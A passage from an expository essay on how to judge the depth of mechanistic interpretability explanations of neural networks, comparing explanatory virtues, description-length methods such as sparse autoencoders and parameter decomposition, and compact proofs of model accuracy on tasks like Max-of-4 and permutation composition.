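The numerator is the probability that explanation E assigns to all the observations together. The denominator is what that probability would be if the observations were independent under E. Unification, Unif(E), is the expected value of the same quantity over the data that researchers might observe. It equals precision (how strongly E constrains the data as a whole) minus power (how strongly E constrains each observation separately).

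For example, suppose E predicts that two neurons are each active in half of all texts, and always in the same ones. E then gives a probability of 1/2 to both being active in a given text, while the product of their separate probabilities is 1/4. The ratio is 2, so the co-explanation when both are active, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, is one bit. A rival explanation that predicts the neurons activate independently would score zero.

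Both formulas give zero for any explanation that predicts every observation with certainty, because all the probabilities are then 1. This fits Ayonrinde and Jaburi's claim that the full trace of a computation unifies nothing. But an exact rule that covered all three bracket neurons would also score zero, although it is just what Kitcher means by unification.

Another virtue, which they take from the physicist David Deutsch, is being hard to vary. An explanation has this virtue if it is at a local maximum of

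hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the data and k(E) is its complexity, for which they discuss three possible measures. At a local maximum, no small edit to the explanation improves the balance between accuracy and complexity. The claim that the bracket neuron "counts unclosed brackets, except in texts about cats" fails if the exception adds no accuracy, because deleting it makes the claim simpler.

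Deutsch's example is the Greek myth that winter comes because Demeter misses her daughter. A storyteller could replace Demeter with another character and keep the same predictions. The explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis doesn't allow such changes. The formula gives the myth the same score if the new character is as simple as Demeter, so the myth fails the test only if the maximum has to be strict, meaning that every small edit makes the score worse.

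An explanation has the last virtue, nomologicity, if it appeals to general laws or universal principles about neural networks. A law in this sense holds in all cases, and not by coincidence. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" is a law, but "all members of this school board are bald" is not, even if it is true.

### How current methods score

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the framework to four methods: clustering, SAEs, circuit analysis and compact proofs. Clustering groups similar inputs or activations and uses a typical member to stand for each group. Compact proofs turn an explanation into a proof of a bound on the network's performance. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate how well each method takes a virtue into account, not the quality of any particular explanation.

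| Method | Causal mechanism | General laws |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Poor | Poor |
| SAEs | Moderate | Poor |
| Circuits | Good | Poor |
| Compact proofs | Good | Moderate |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also rate clustering, SAEs and circuits as poor on unification. Researchers usually study circuits one at a time, and they do not prefer explanations in which circuits for related tasks share parts. They also have no laws for predicting which circuits a network will contain. An SAE uses the same dictionary for all activations in a layer, which gives it some co-explanatory power. But researchers often enlarge the dictionary or let more features be active without clear justification, and some features help reconstruct the activations but have little effect on the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore suspect that SAE explanations are too easy to vary.

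More broadly, they complain that interpretability could become a catalogue. They compare counting a model's features to naming all the beetles in an ecosystem without learning how the species evolved or interact. They cite induction heads (attention heads that continue patterns from earlier in the text) as a better example because there is evidence that models reuse them for many tasks.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi based the ratings on their own judgement. They publish a rubric with three levels for each virtue so that others can repeat the ratings, but readers could interpret its wording differently. For instance, a method gets a moderate rating for laws if it appeals to them implicitly. SAEs assume that networks in general represent sparse features as directions, and another reader might count that assumption as an implicit appeal to a law.

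### Whether general laws make an explanation vague

A law about all networks may explain very little about any one of them. "Training produces features that help to predict the next token" probably applies to every language model, but nobody could use it to work out what the bracket neuron does. The account of modular addition based on the Chinese remainder theorem is a less extreme example.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi can reply that their framework already penalises vagueness, because it treats precision as a separate virtue. They contrast saying that dropped objects fall because of gravity with saying that they accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared. Both statements are general, but the second is more precise because it rules out far more possible outcomes.

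Hitchcock and Woodward's comparison of Newton with Galileo suggests a better reply. Newton's laws deepen the explanation of a fall on Earth because they contain variables, such as the planet's mass, whose values on Earth determine Galileo's narrower law. Similarly, a broader law about networks would deepen the explanation of one network if it showed which features of that network its mechanism depends on. The derivation of the integral in modular addition does this on a small scale by showing that the doubled angle depends on the shape of ReLU and would disappear with a linear function.

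Few of the laws researchers have found so far are of this kind. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* argues for a "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory of how networks train. The evidence includes neural scaling laws, exactly solvable training problems, and similar representations across different models. Most of this work describes coarse statistics of training and performance, such as how well a network does on test data, and aims to predict the average case accurately. A scaling law can help developers decide how to divide their computing budget, but it doesn't identify the algorithm a particular network has learned.

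The paper also describes current understanding as primitive, with theory playing little part in everyday practice. It compares learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and predicts that the two fields will support each other. One aim is to cover a network's internal representations and final weights as well as its training. But the paper predicts that the theory will break down in many small or handcrafted cases, which may include some of the toy networks that researchers currently understand best.

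## Depth as a shorter description

Strevens and Weslake give reasons to leave detail out of an explanation, but neither offers a way to calculate how much. The minimum description length (MDL) principle does. It prefers the explanation that lets someone describe the data in the fewest bits, using a code with two parts:

L(data) = L(E) + L(data | E)

L(E) is the number of bits needed to state explanation E, and L(data | E) is the number needed to correct its errors. If depth means a shorter description, the deepest explanation is the one with the lowest total.

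Suppose a researcher wants to send a colleague the bracket neuron's activations on 1,000 texts, most of them about 100 tokens long. With made-up numbers, the rule "count the unclosed brackets" takes 100 bits to state and gives the wrong value for 20 texts. Each correction takes about 14 bits (10 to identify the text and 4 to give the right value), so the total is about 380 bits. A rule that also uses the length of the text takes 150 bits and leaves two errors, for a total of about 178. Adding an exception for texts about cats would add 40 bits and, if it fixed one error, remove only 14, so the rule with text length and no exception gives the shortest message of the three.

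### Counting things, bits and programs

Simplicity can mean at least three things. Parsimony is the number of separate parts in an explanation, such as features or components. Conciseness is the number of bits it takes to write the explanation in a given code. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. No algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so people can only put upper bounds on it by finding programs that produce the explanation.

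These measures can rank explanations differently. At 8 bits per number, a list of 100 arbitrary weights takes 800 bits. A list of the 113 values of cos(2π·14a/113), one of the waves that Nanda and colleagues found in their network, takes 904 bits, so the arbitrary list is both more parsimonious and more concise. But a line of code about 50 characters long, or 400 bits, can print every value of the wave, while the arbitrary weights almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list itself.

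Parsimony and conciseness can disagree about SAEs. Suppose two SAEs reconstruct the same activations with the same error. One has 16,384 features, of which 50 are active at a time, and the other has 1,048,576 features, of which 40 are active. To describe an activation, someone has to say which features are active and how strongly. With k active features out of D, naming the active set takes log₂ of the number of ways to choose k things from D. In simplified arithmetic, with 8 bits for each strength, the costs per activation are:

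| | 16,384 features | 1,048,576 features |
|---|---|---|
| Active features | 50 | 40 |
| Bits to name them | 486 | 641 |
| Bits for their strengths | 400 | 320 |
| Total bits | 886 | 961 |

The larger dictionary is sparser because it uses ten fewer active features, but it gives a longer description because picking each feature out of a million takes more bits than the ten missing features save. It would need to use only 36 active features to give the shorter description.

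The table leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionaries. If each feature is a vector of 768 numbers at 8 bits each, the dictionaries take about 100 million and 6.4 billion bits. Over a billion activations, that adds only 0.1 and 6.4 bits per activation, but with a small dataset the dictionary could make up most of the total bits.

### Sparse autoencoders as compression

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed choosing between SAEs by description length instead of sparsity. They treat an SAE as a way of transmitting activations. For each activation, the sender transmits the active features and their strengths. The sender also transmits, once, the decoder that turns them back into activations. Their upper estimate of the description length per activation is k·(B + log₂ D) bits, where B is the number of bits for each strength. This estimate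 counts the bits needed to identify each active feature separately, so it gives higher totals for the two dictionaries above (1,100 and 1,120 bits), but the smaller dictionary still has the shorter description.

Ayonrinde and colleagues applied their formula to an existing SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 features, 65 of them active on average. At 7 bits per strength, the SAE's description takes 1,405 bits per token, while sending the network's 768 activations directly takes 5,376. The sparsest possible dictionary would have a separate feature for every possible text of 128 tokens, with only one active at a time. They give 13,993 bits for this case, but their formula gives about 2,006. They seem to have multiplied the 1,999 bits for the feature's name by the 7 bits for its strength instead of adding them. The SAE's description is the shortest with either figure. But as they acknowledge, the comparison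 is not quite fair, because the SAE captures only 93% of the variance and the other two codes are exact.

They did hold the reconstruction error fixed in an experiment on MNIST, a dataset of images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs with different dictionary sizes and levels of sparsity to the same error, then rounded the feature strengths as coarsely as that error allowed, to about 5 bits each. SAEs with many active features learned small fragments of digits, while those with large dictionaries and few active features learned nearly whole digits, much like memorised examples. The SAE with the shortest description was between these extremes, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits share. This is encouraging because nothing in the method specifically favours strokes. But people already know that strokes are a sensible way to divide up a digit, and they have no similar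 knowledge for checking a language model's features.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also use description length to decide when feature splitting is worthwhile. Feature splitting happens when a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones, such as dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts. In their toy example, a text can have property A, property B, both or neither. An SAE can use one feature per property and activate both when A and B occur together. Or it can add a third feature for "A and B" and use the original two only when one property occurs alone. Adding the third feature always makes the SAE sparser, because at most one feature is active at a time.

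Splitting features A and B into three (A alone, B alone, and both together) doesn't always shorten the description. A feature that is active with probability p takes an average of H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) bits per text to describe. If A and B each occur in 10% of texts, independently, two features take 0.938 bits and three take 0.954, so splitting makes the description longer. If A and B still each occur in 10% of texts but occur together in 8%, three features take 0.685 bits, and splitting makes the description shorter.

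Description length can favour a less sparse SAE. Every bird is an animal, so a code can record whether the "animal" feature is active and record the "bird" feature only when it is. If 20% of texts are about animals and half of those are about birds, this code takes 0.922 bits per text, compared with 0.938 for separate "bird" and "other animal" features. It is shorter even though more features are active on average.

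Ayonrinde and colleagues use description length only to choose among already trained SAEs, so finding the best one can mean training many. They suggest that future SAEs could minimise description length directly.

### Describing the weights instead of the activations

Activations are the results of a network's computation, so a short description of them may explain little about how the network produces them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies the MDL principle to the weights. Its method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), is designed to minimise the description length of the mechanisms the network uses on each input.

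APD treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and splits it into a sum of vectors, called parameter components. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in many neurons across several layers, one component would ideally contain all the weights that store it. Removing that component would then change the output only when the network needs the fact.

Training pushes the components towards three properties:

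- **Faithfulness:** the components add up to the original weights.
- **Minimality:** as few components as possible are needed to reproduce the output on any one input. APD estimates how much each component contributes to the output, runs the network with only the top contributors, and adjusts them to match the original output.
- **Simplicity:** each component's matrices have low rank. A matrix of rank one is the product of two vectors, so with m rows and n columns it takes only m + n numbers to describe, not m·n.

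Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy networks whose mechanisms they knew. In one, 40 input features shared 10 hidden dimensions. APD found components that pointed in almost exactly the right directions (average cosine similarity 0.996), though they were about 6% too small. Another network computed 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x) with only 50 neurons. APD found a component for each function even though the functions shared neurons. When the neurons were divided between two layers, APD again found the functions, but more of its components mixed two functions.

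Unlike an SAE, APD can't freely add narrower features to become sparser, because the components still have to add up to the original weights. But it needed careful tuning, and each component took as much memory as the whole network.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the memory cost by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, which researchers can later group into full components. Christensen and Smith (*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, 2025) adapted this method to transformers. They recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy model with an induction head and found subcomponents in GPT-2 Small for concepts such as golf and basketball.

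*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to all of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model except its embedding matrices. Its method, VPD, uses a stricter test for which subcomponents can be ignored. Removing any combination of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents, wholly or partly, must leave the output nearly unchanged. During training, an adversary searches for the combinations that change the output most. Without such a test, a decomposition could have a separate component for every training input and use only one at a time. That decomposition would look extremely short but reveal nothing about how the network works.

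VPD used about 10,000 of its 38,912 available subcomponents, and an average of 205 at each position in a text. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number available from half to four times 38,912, the number used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. They compared VPD with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP layer's output from its input. The number of features the transcoders used grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary, a sign of feature splitting.

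The figure of 205 doesn't include the extra description needed to correct errors. Running the model with only the important subcomponents raises its loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached with about 12% of its training compute. The adversary can also still break the decomposition. After 20 steps of searching for damaging combinations, the divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83, but after 320 steps it was 40.

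### Compositional interpretability

Gauderis and colleagues, whose paper appeared at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, give a general theory of when a shorter decomposition makes a better explanation. They separate a model's structure, meaning its parts and their connections, from what each part computes. A researcher can explain a part from either side, and the two explanations have to agree. In symbols,

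I_S = I_C ∘ ⟦·⟧

Here ⟦·⟧ takes each part to the function it computes, I_C assigns explanations to functions, and I_S assigns explanations directly to parts. Mathematicians say that such a diagram commutes, meaning that both routes give the same result. For example, someone might label an attention head "carries the subject forward" because of its place in a circuit. If the head moves punctuation instead, the label fails the condition. The condition also rules out explanations based only on the model's overall behaviour.

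Gauderis and colleagues put an upper bound on the length of an explanation by adding two quantities. Representation complexity is the number of bits needed to describe the parts and their connections. Interpretation complexity is the number needed to relate what the parts compute to human concepts. Because researchers know a network's weights exactly, they can set a maximum error and look for the shortest explanation within it, instead of balancing length against error as they would with noisy data.

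A compressive refinement replaces a decomposition with one that computes the same function but has lower representation complexity. Gauderis and colleagues illustrate it with a linear classifier that takes 64 inputs and scores two animals and two colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire in the diagram. As a single matrix, the classifier takes 2,096 bits. A version with separate outputs for animals and colours, in which the colour part still takes input from a hidden layer it doesn't need, takes 1,824. Removing that connection reduces the total to 1,744 and makes it obvious that the animal and colour scores are independent.

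The last version can be shortened further. Because the classifier is linear, the two matrices that lead to the animal scores can be multiplied into one, which reduces the total to 1,136 bits by the same accounting. A refinement can therefore improve a decomposition without showing that the decomposition has reached the right parts.

A decomposition with a shorter description may have parts that are harder for people to understand. Under the parsimony criterion, a refinement shortens the total only if it saves at least as many bits of representation as it adds in interpretation, which follows from defining the total as the sum of the two. To guarantee that compression helps, Gauderis and colleagues need the stronger condition that the code never gives a shorter representation to a model that is harder to interpret.

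They hope for such a code because of a conjecture they call the weak principle of explanatory optimism, which says that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a system that has learned explanatory knowledge. The formal results hold even if the conjecture is false, but then there may be no compressed version to find. A further assumption, compositional sparsity, is that the function breaks down into a manageable number of parts that each depend on only a few variables. This keeps the diagram from becoming enormous.

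Gauderis and colleagues don't build a code that meets their condition, and they note that the code in their worked example doesn't meet it. Their theory shows what someone would have to measure to know that a shorter decomposition is easier to understand, but researchers have studied interpretation complexity less than any other part of the theory.

### Length depends on the language

The number of bits in a description depends on the language it is written in. Someone who can already use the term "induction head" can describe certain circuits more briefly than someone who has to define it first.

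The standard reply comes from the theory of Kolmogorov complexity. Description lengths in any two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This constant hardly matters when the aim is to describe a whole network on billions of tokens, but an explanation of one attention head may be shorter than the translator.

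Even small choices within a code can reverse a ranking. If the strengths in the SAE example take 16 bits instead of 8, the larger dictionary gives the shorter description, at 1,281 bits compared with 1,286 for the smaller one. Ayonrinde and colleagues can answer this objection because their procedure sets the precision by rounding until the error reaches its limit. Braun and colleagues do not resolve a similar problem. They measure simplicity by the rank of matrices within layers, so a computation spread over several layers can seem more complex than essentially the same computation in one layer.

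Gauderis and colleagues accept that description length depends on the interpreter's goals, prior knowledge and abilities. We can therefore use it to compare explanations for the same reader in the same code, but not as a universal scale of depth.

### The shortest code may be unreadable

A compressed file is shorter than the text it encodes, but nobody can read it. The shortest description of a network could be equally useless to people.

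Ayonrinde and colleagues respond by allowing only codes that satisfy independent additivity, which means the explanation of several features together is the sum of the explanations of each feature alone. Otherwise a reader would have to learn how features interact, and a dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs. An ordinary SAE meets this requirement because its decoder adds vectors, but a general nonlinear decoder does not. The requirement doesn't guarantee that any individual feature makes sense, so Gauderis and colleagues add a separate penalty for interpretation.

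There is some evidence that short descriptions can be readable. Bushnaq and colleagues showed a language model several texts that activated a subcomponent and one that did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. After they excluded subcomponents of slight importance, VPD's scores were comparable to those of transcoders trained in the usual way. This suggests that subcomponents respond to coherent kinds of text, but a person could recognise the kind of text without knowing what the subcomponent does with it.

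Standard measures of description length also ignore how long a reader would take to work out an answer, as Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge. Proof length reflects this time better, because it includes the steps needed to check a result as well as the statement of it.

### A short description may omit the hard part

An explanation can be short because it leaves out whatever is difficult to explain. Bushnaq and colleagues give an example in which their model reads "< u , v" and predicts a closing angle bracket. They found a graph of just 14 subcomponents that predicts correctly when the other subcomponents are mostly switched off, but fails completely when an adversary can switch them partly back on. For a closely related prediction, one token after "u", a graph trained to withstand the adversary has 162 subcomponents.

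The two-part code adds length for what an explanation omits, but how much it adds depends on how researchers test the explanation. A test that only switches the other subcomponents off misses the errors that the adversary finds, so the total for the 14-part graph comes out too low.

Even the larger graph shows only how strongly one subcomponent influences another, not the function that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that minimising the length of the weights in use is only a proxy for minimising the length of the computation, and that they have no principled measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

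In modular addition, description length favours the deeper explanation, that the neurons perform numerical integration, only when the data to be described include the network's weights. If the data are only the network's answers, "it adds modulo 59" is a very short description, and the integration account adds bits without correcting any errors. The account saves bits in describing the weights because it implies that each neuron's output phase is double its input phase. In simplified arithmetic, listing both phases for 512 neurons at 8 bits each takes 8,192 bits. Listing only the input phases takes 4,096 bits, plus the bits needed to state the rule and correct small deviations from it.

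## Depth as a shorter proof of what the network does

A short description of a network can leave calculation to its reader, and proof length counts that calculation. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) proposes turning an explanation into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least some number b. The paper scores each proof by how much computation it takes and how close b is to the true accuracy. A deeper explanation should make it possible to prove a good bound with less computation.

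Compact proofs are a way of judging explanations but not of finding them, so researchers can apply the proofs to any causal-mechanistic explanation, however they arrived at it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that SAEs and circuit analysis are ways of both finding and judging explanations.

### From an explanation to a proof

Such a proof consists of a program that computes a number from a network's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. People write the argument once, and it is short compared with the computation, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

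Some of these programs require no understanding. One that always returns 0 is valid, because no accuracy is below 0, and it takes almost no computation. One that runs the network on every possible input returns the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. Someone could also run the network on half of the inputs and, if every answer was right, prove an accuracy of at least 50%. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross told the podcast host Filan that the line between these extremes is the baseline for a proof without understanding. An explanation has to prove a higher accuracy than this baseline does with the same amount of computation.

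Only the time needed to check the proof counts toward its length, so months spent studying the network add nothing. The program also can't assume the explanation is true, so a false explanation may give a useless bound but never one that is too high.

Every explanation leaves something out, and the proof has to allow for it. Gross and colleagues use what they call pessimal ablation, which sets the unexplained parts to whichever of their possible values would hurt performance most. If the answer is still right, it must also be right with the real values. Ordinary ablation, which replaces the unexplained parts with zeros or averages, can't guarantee this, because the real values might hurt performance more.

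### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tested the proposal on a task they call Max-of-4. The input is a sequence of four tokens, each a number from 0 to 63, and the network has to output the largest. They trained 151 one-layer transformers with one attention head and no MLP, which averaged 99.92% accuracy.

The networks solve the task by attending to larger tokens and copying them. In the QK circuit, a token's attention score rises by about 1.24 each time the token goes up by 1, so 40 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 39. The score hardly depends on the last token in the sequence, where the network gives its answer. The OV circuit adds most to the logit of whichever token the head attends to. It is unreliable for tokens below about 7, but only about one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of such tokens.

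By the paper's average figures, on the sequence 12, 5, 39, 40 the head gives 40 about 77% of its attention and 39 about 23%. Copying a token puts its logit about 21.7 above a typical other logit, so the logit for 40 exceeds the logit for 39 by roughly (0.77 − 0.23) · 21.7, or about 12. The direct path from the last token to the output, which skips the attention head, contributes only about 2.5 on average, too little to change the answer.

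The sequence 40, 39, 39, 39 is harder. The three 39s reduce 40's share of the attention to 53%, and 40 wins by only about 1.5, a margin the direct path could overturn. A proof that uses the direct path's actual effect when the last token is 39 can determine whether the network gets the sequence right. A proof that requires less computation might assume the most harmful effect that any last token could have, and would then have to count this sequence as wrong even if the network gets it right.

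Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that used different amounts of this explanation. These are the averages for four of them, with the last two columns rounded to powers of two:

| Proof | Accuracy bound | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 0.9531 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Quadratic QK | 0.316 | 2²¹ | 2¹² |

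The last column gives the unexplained dimensionality, the number of free parameters left to measure if the proof's claims about the network's structure are true. The brute-force proof makes no claims about structure and treats the network as an unknown function that gives 64 logits for each of 64⁴ sequences. That leaves 64⁴ × 64 = 2³⁰ numbers to measure, or just over a billion.

The cubic proof, whose computation grows with the cube of the number of tokens, splits the network into the QK circuit, the OV circuit and the direct path. Each has a 64 × 64 table of effects, and two smaller tables cover the effects of position. The five tables have 12,800 entries in total, or 2¹⁴ to the nearest power of two.

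The cubic proof also avoids checking every sequence. Attention takes a weighted average, so a sequence with several different smaller tokens can't do worse than a simpler sequence that repeats the most harmful of them. The program therefore only has to check sequences with at most three distinct tokens (the largest, the last and one other). It assumes the worst case over their order, which weakens the bound only slightly because position has almost no effect on the networks' output.

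The sub-cubic proofs use the rule about larger tokens. Tokens far enough below the maximum get so little attention that the program can treat them all as if they were the most harmful one. It also uses the worst case for the direct path, as in the example above.

The quadratic QK proof goes further by not computing the full table of attention scores. It uses one trend from the weights, that larger tokens get more attention, and puts an easily computed upper limit on everything else in the table.

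### A shorter proof needs a bound that survives

A shorter proof is evidence of a deeper explanation only if its bound stays close to the network's true accuracy. Judged by length alone, the program that always returns a bound of 0 would show the deepest understanding, and the quadratic QK proof would look like a deeper explanation than the cubic one. The quadratic proof uses a sixteenth of the operations and leaves about a quarter as many dimensions unexplained, but it guarantees an accuracy of only 32% for networks that get nearly everything right.

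The clearest comparisons are between proofs that require the same amount of computation. One technique in the sub-cubic proofs bounds the sum of two effects that depend on the same variable. Suppose the first effect is 10 − y, where y is 0 or 10, and the second is y plus or minus 1. Their sum is always at least 9. A program that minimises each effect separately gets 0 and −1, which proves only that the sum is at least −1. If it first moves y, the predictable part of the second effect, to the first, it gets 10 and −1, which add up to the correct minimum of 9.

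This helps only if someone knows which parts of the network are nearly constant. That knowledge improves the sub-cubic bound from 0.349 to 0.702 for about the same number of operations.

Another comparison applies the same proof strategy to different networks. Several strategies treat the table of attention scores as a single trend, which is more accurate for some networks than for others. The bounds tended to be tighter where it was more accurate, so faithfulness improves the bound even when the proof's length stays the same. Even for the strategy with the clearest relationship, though, this accuracy explained only about 41% of the variation in the bounds.

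Across all the strategies, however, proofs that used more understanding gave worse bounds. Gross and colleagues call this an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. They say this happens because more compression usually loses more information, however good the compression is. Proof length and tightness therefore don't give a single ranking. One proof beats another outright if it takes no more computation and is at least as tight, and is better in one of these respects. Ranking the cubic and sub-cubic proofs requires deciding how much accuracy to give up for a given saving in computation.

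The part of an explanation that a person would find most illuminating may reduce computation less than another part does. The largest drop in the number of operations, from 2⁴⁷ to 2²⁵, relies mainly on a fact about weighted averages that holds for any one-layer transformer without MLP layers. The rule that larger tokens get more attention, which most people would give as the explanation, reduces the number only from 2²⁵ to 2²¹.

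The cubic proof's advantage over brute force grows with the size of the task. For sequences of 20 tokens, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and gave an average bound of 88.4%. Its unexplained dimensionality was still about 2¹⁴, while brute force's rose to 2¹²⁶.

Gross and colleagues could not efficiently bound the OV circuit without multiplying out its matrices. The network has to copy 64 tokens through vectors of only 32 numbers, so it can't copy them perfectly, and they did not understand how it copies them so well. Proof length is useful here for finding gaps in understanding, because the part of the proof that took a lot of computation was also a part they couldn't explain.

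### The length of the trace, not of the weights

Bushnaq, who also worked on the parameter decomposition methods, argues in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that it is premature to worry about the trade-off between an explanation's length and its precision. He says his understanding of how GPT-4 can talk is like a 17th-century scholar's understanding of how a Toyota Corolla can move. The scholar needs an explanation of how combustion engines work, not a shorter blueprint of every plate and cable. Likewise, Bushnaq wants a sketch of a program that he could write himself and that could talk.

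In a reply collected in *All of Jason Gross's Comments + Replies*, Gross argued that the blueprint is the wrong thing to measure. He took the brute-force explanation of a network to be the trace of running it on every piece of its training data, rather than its list of weights. A scholar who already knew that a spark can jump between metal plates and that petrol burns and expands could in principle follow a frame-by-frame account of the moving car, if he could hold it all in his head. The corresponding building blocks of neural networks are additions and multiplications, which people already understand.

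How much the cubic proof compresses a Max-of-4 network depends on the baseline. The proof contains 12,800 table entries and each network has only 8,320 weights, so the proof doesn't compress the list of weights. But it takes about four million times less work than tracing the network on all 16.8 million sequences.

On Hitchcock and Woodward's account, a network's complete weights seemed to be its deepest explanation. Measuring the trace solves this problem, because getting an answer about every input from the weights alone requires the entire trace.

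Gross answers the complaint about blueprints well, but only partly meets Bushnaq's request. An account of how a combustion engine works would probably shorten the trace a great deal, since the same few steps repeat thousands of times a minute. But a proof can also be short because of a clever inequality from which nobody could learn how to build an engine, and Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

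### Two accounts of how networks combine permutations

Proofs have been more informative in a dispute about a task closely related to modular addition. The network receives two permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects and must output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying one after the other. There are 120 permutations of five objects, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. These permutations form a group called S₅. Addition modulo p is the same kind of task with a simpler group.

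Chughtai and colleagues (2023) claimed that such networks represent the two input permutations as matrices, multiply them, and score each possible answer by comparing it with the product. Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of network and argued instead that its neurons sort permutations into classes, called cosets, and that a neuron responds the same way to every member of a class. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tried to settle the disagreement with compact proofs.

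The coset account is easiest to follow for a single neuron. Suppose the network combines y followed by x, and the neuron detects whether the combined permutation moves the object in place 2 to place 5. Say y moves that object to place j, and x fills place 5 with whatever is in place i. The object ends up in place 5 if i = j, so the neuron's weight for x only needs to depend on i, and its weight for y only on j. Each weight takes five values instead of 120, and the two cancel when i = j.

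This is true of the networks, but it doesn't determine what the neuron does when i and j differ. The two weights might nearly cancel in many of those cases too, and then the network would make mistakes. The account also places few limits on the neuron's output weights and doesn't mention the network's bias terms. The matrix account instead treats the ReLU step, where the multiplication is supposed to happen, as a black box.

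Wu and colleagues found a more specific pattern that fits both accounts. In its simplest form, a circuit has five numbers, s₁ to s₅, one for each place. The neuron in the example computes

ReLU(sᵢ − sⱼ)

and lowers the score of every answer that moves the object in place 2 to place 5, relative to other answers. The circuit has a neuron for each of the 25 pairs of places. The correct answer never loses points in this way, because wherever it moves an object, i equals j and the neuron outputs zero. Any wrong answer loses points from at least one neuron, provided the five numbers are all different.

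The margin by which the correct answer's logit exceeds a wrong answer's depends only on how the two answers differ, not on the particular x and y. An idealised network that followed the pattern exactly would therefore behave the same way on all 14,400 inputs, so a single run is enough to check it. The proof then bounds how far the real network's logits can be from the idealised ones, and counts an input as correct if the idealised network's margin is larger than this bound.

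Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅ and compared three ways of bounding their accuracy. Brute force gave a bound of 100% and took 2.20 seconds on average. The proof based on the new account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but its average bound was 50.4% because its bound was near zero for roughly half of them. The proof based on cosets gave a bound of 0% for every network.

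Many of the new account's failures had one of two causes. In some networks the five numbers differed between neurons of the same circuit, and in others some of the 25 pairs were missing. Among the 55 networks with neither defect, the average bound was 91.7%. So the proofs failed largely where the explanation was wrong, and Wu and colleagues discovered those errors by trying to write the proofs.

The 0% does not show that the coset account is false. All 100 networks had the properties that both earlier groups reported, and for an individual set of input weights, having both properties is equivalent to having the new one. The earlier accounts lacked a precise description of how the weights within a neuron, and the neurons within a circuit, fit together. Wu and colleagues treat a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation but an empty bound as only weak evidence against one. People have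 to translate an informal explanation into a proof by hand, and they may assume a worse case than necessary.

The new account is also deeper by the standard of answering more questions. Two of the matrix representations of S₅ have the same dimension, yet networks learn one much more often than the other. Chughtai and colleagues' account didn't explain why. The new account attributes this to circuit size, since a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common representation and at least 100 for the rare one.

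Causal interventions had not revealed the gap. Stander and colleagues intervened on their networks and found nothing that contradicted the coset account. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which that account could not be true, and the results went in the same direction.

### Small errors become large in the worst case

Small unexplained errors can make a bound useless, which is a serious weakness of proof length as a measure of depth. Suppose a network adds up 10,000 small errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are independent and random, the total is typically about 1 in size, but a proof that uses no information about the signs has to allow for a total of 100. Further layers make this worse. If each of twelve layers could at most double an error, the proof would have to allow for the error growing 4,096 times larger, even if the layers actually shrink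 it.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with just a few matrices. Treating the table of attention scores as a single trend leaves a small error. Simplifying each matrix that produces the table takes less computation, but then the proof has to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became trivial. Yip and colleagues' linear-time bounds for modular addition are also far looser than the errors they measured.

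A failed proof may not show a failure of understanding. Gross and colleagues say that the obstacles to proofs are obstacles to understanding networks, but they also speculate that there is often no short, human-readable reason why random errors don't build up across layers. If so, judging an explanation by whether it yields a compact proof penalises it for omitting a reason that doesn't exist. In the example with 10,000 errors, "the signs are unrelated, so they mostly cancel" may be all there is to know, and no proof can use it without checking the signs.

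Researchers have tried to keep the proofs and reduce the errors. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build a proof from a crosscoder, which is like an SAE but uses one set of features to represent the activations of several layers. With this method, researchers could avoid writing a new proof by hand for every network and task. The proof assumes that the features act separately, so wherever several of them affect the same MLP neuron, their interaction adds to the error.

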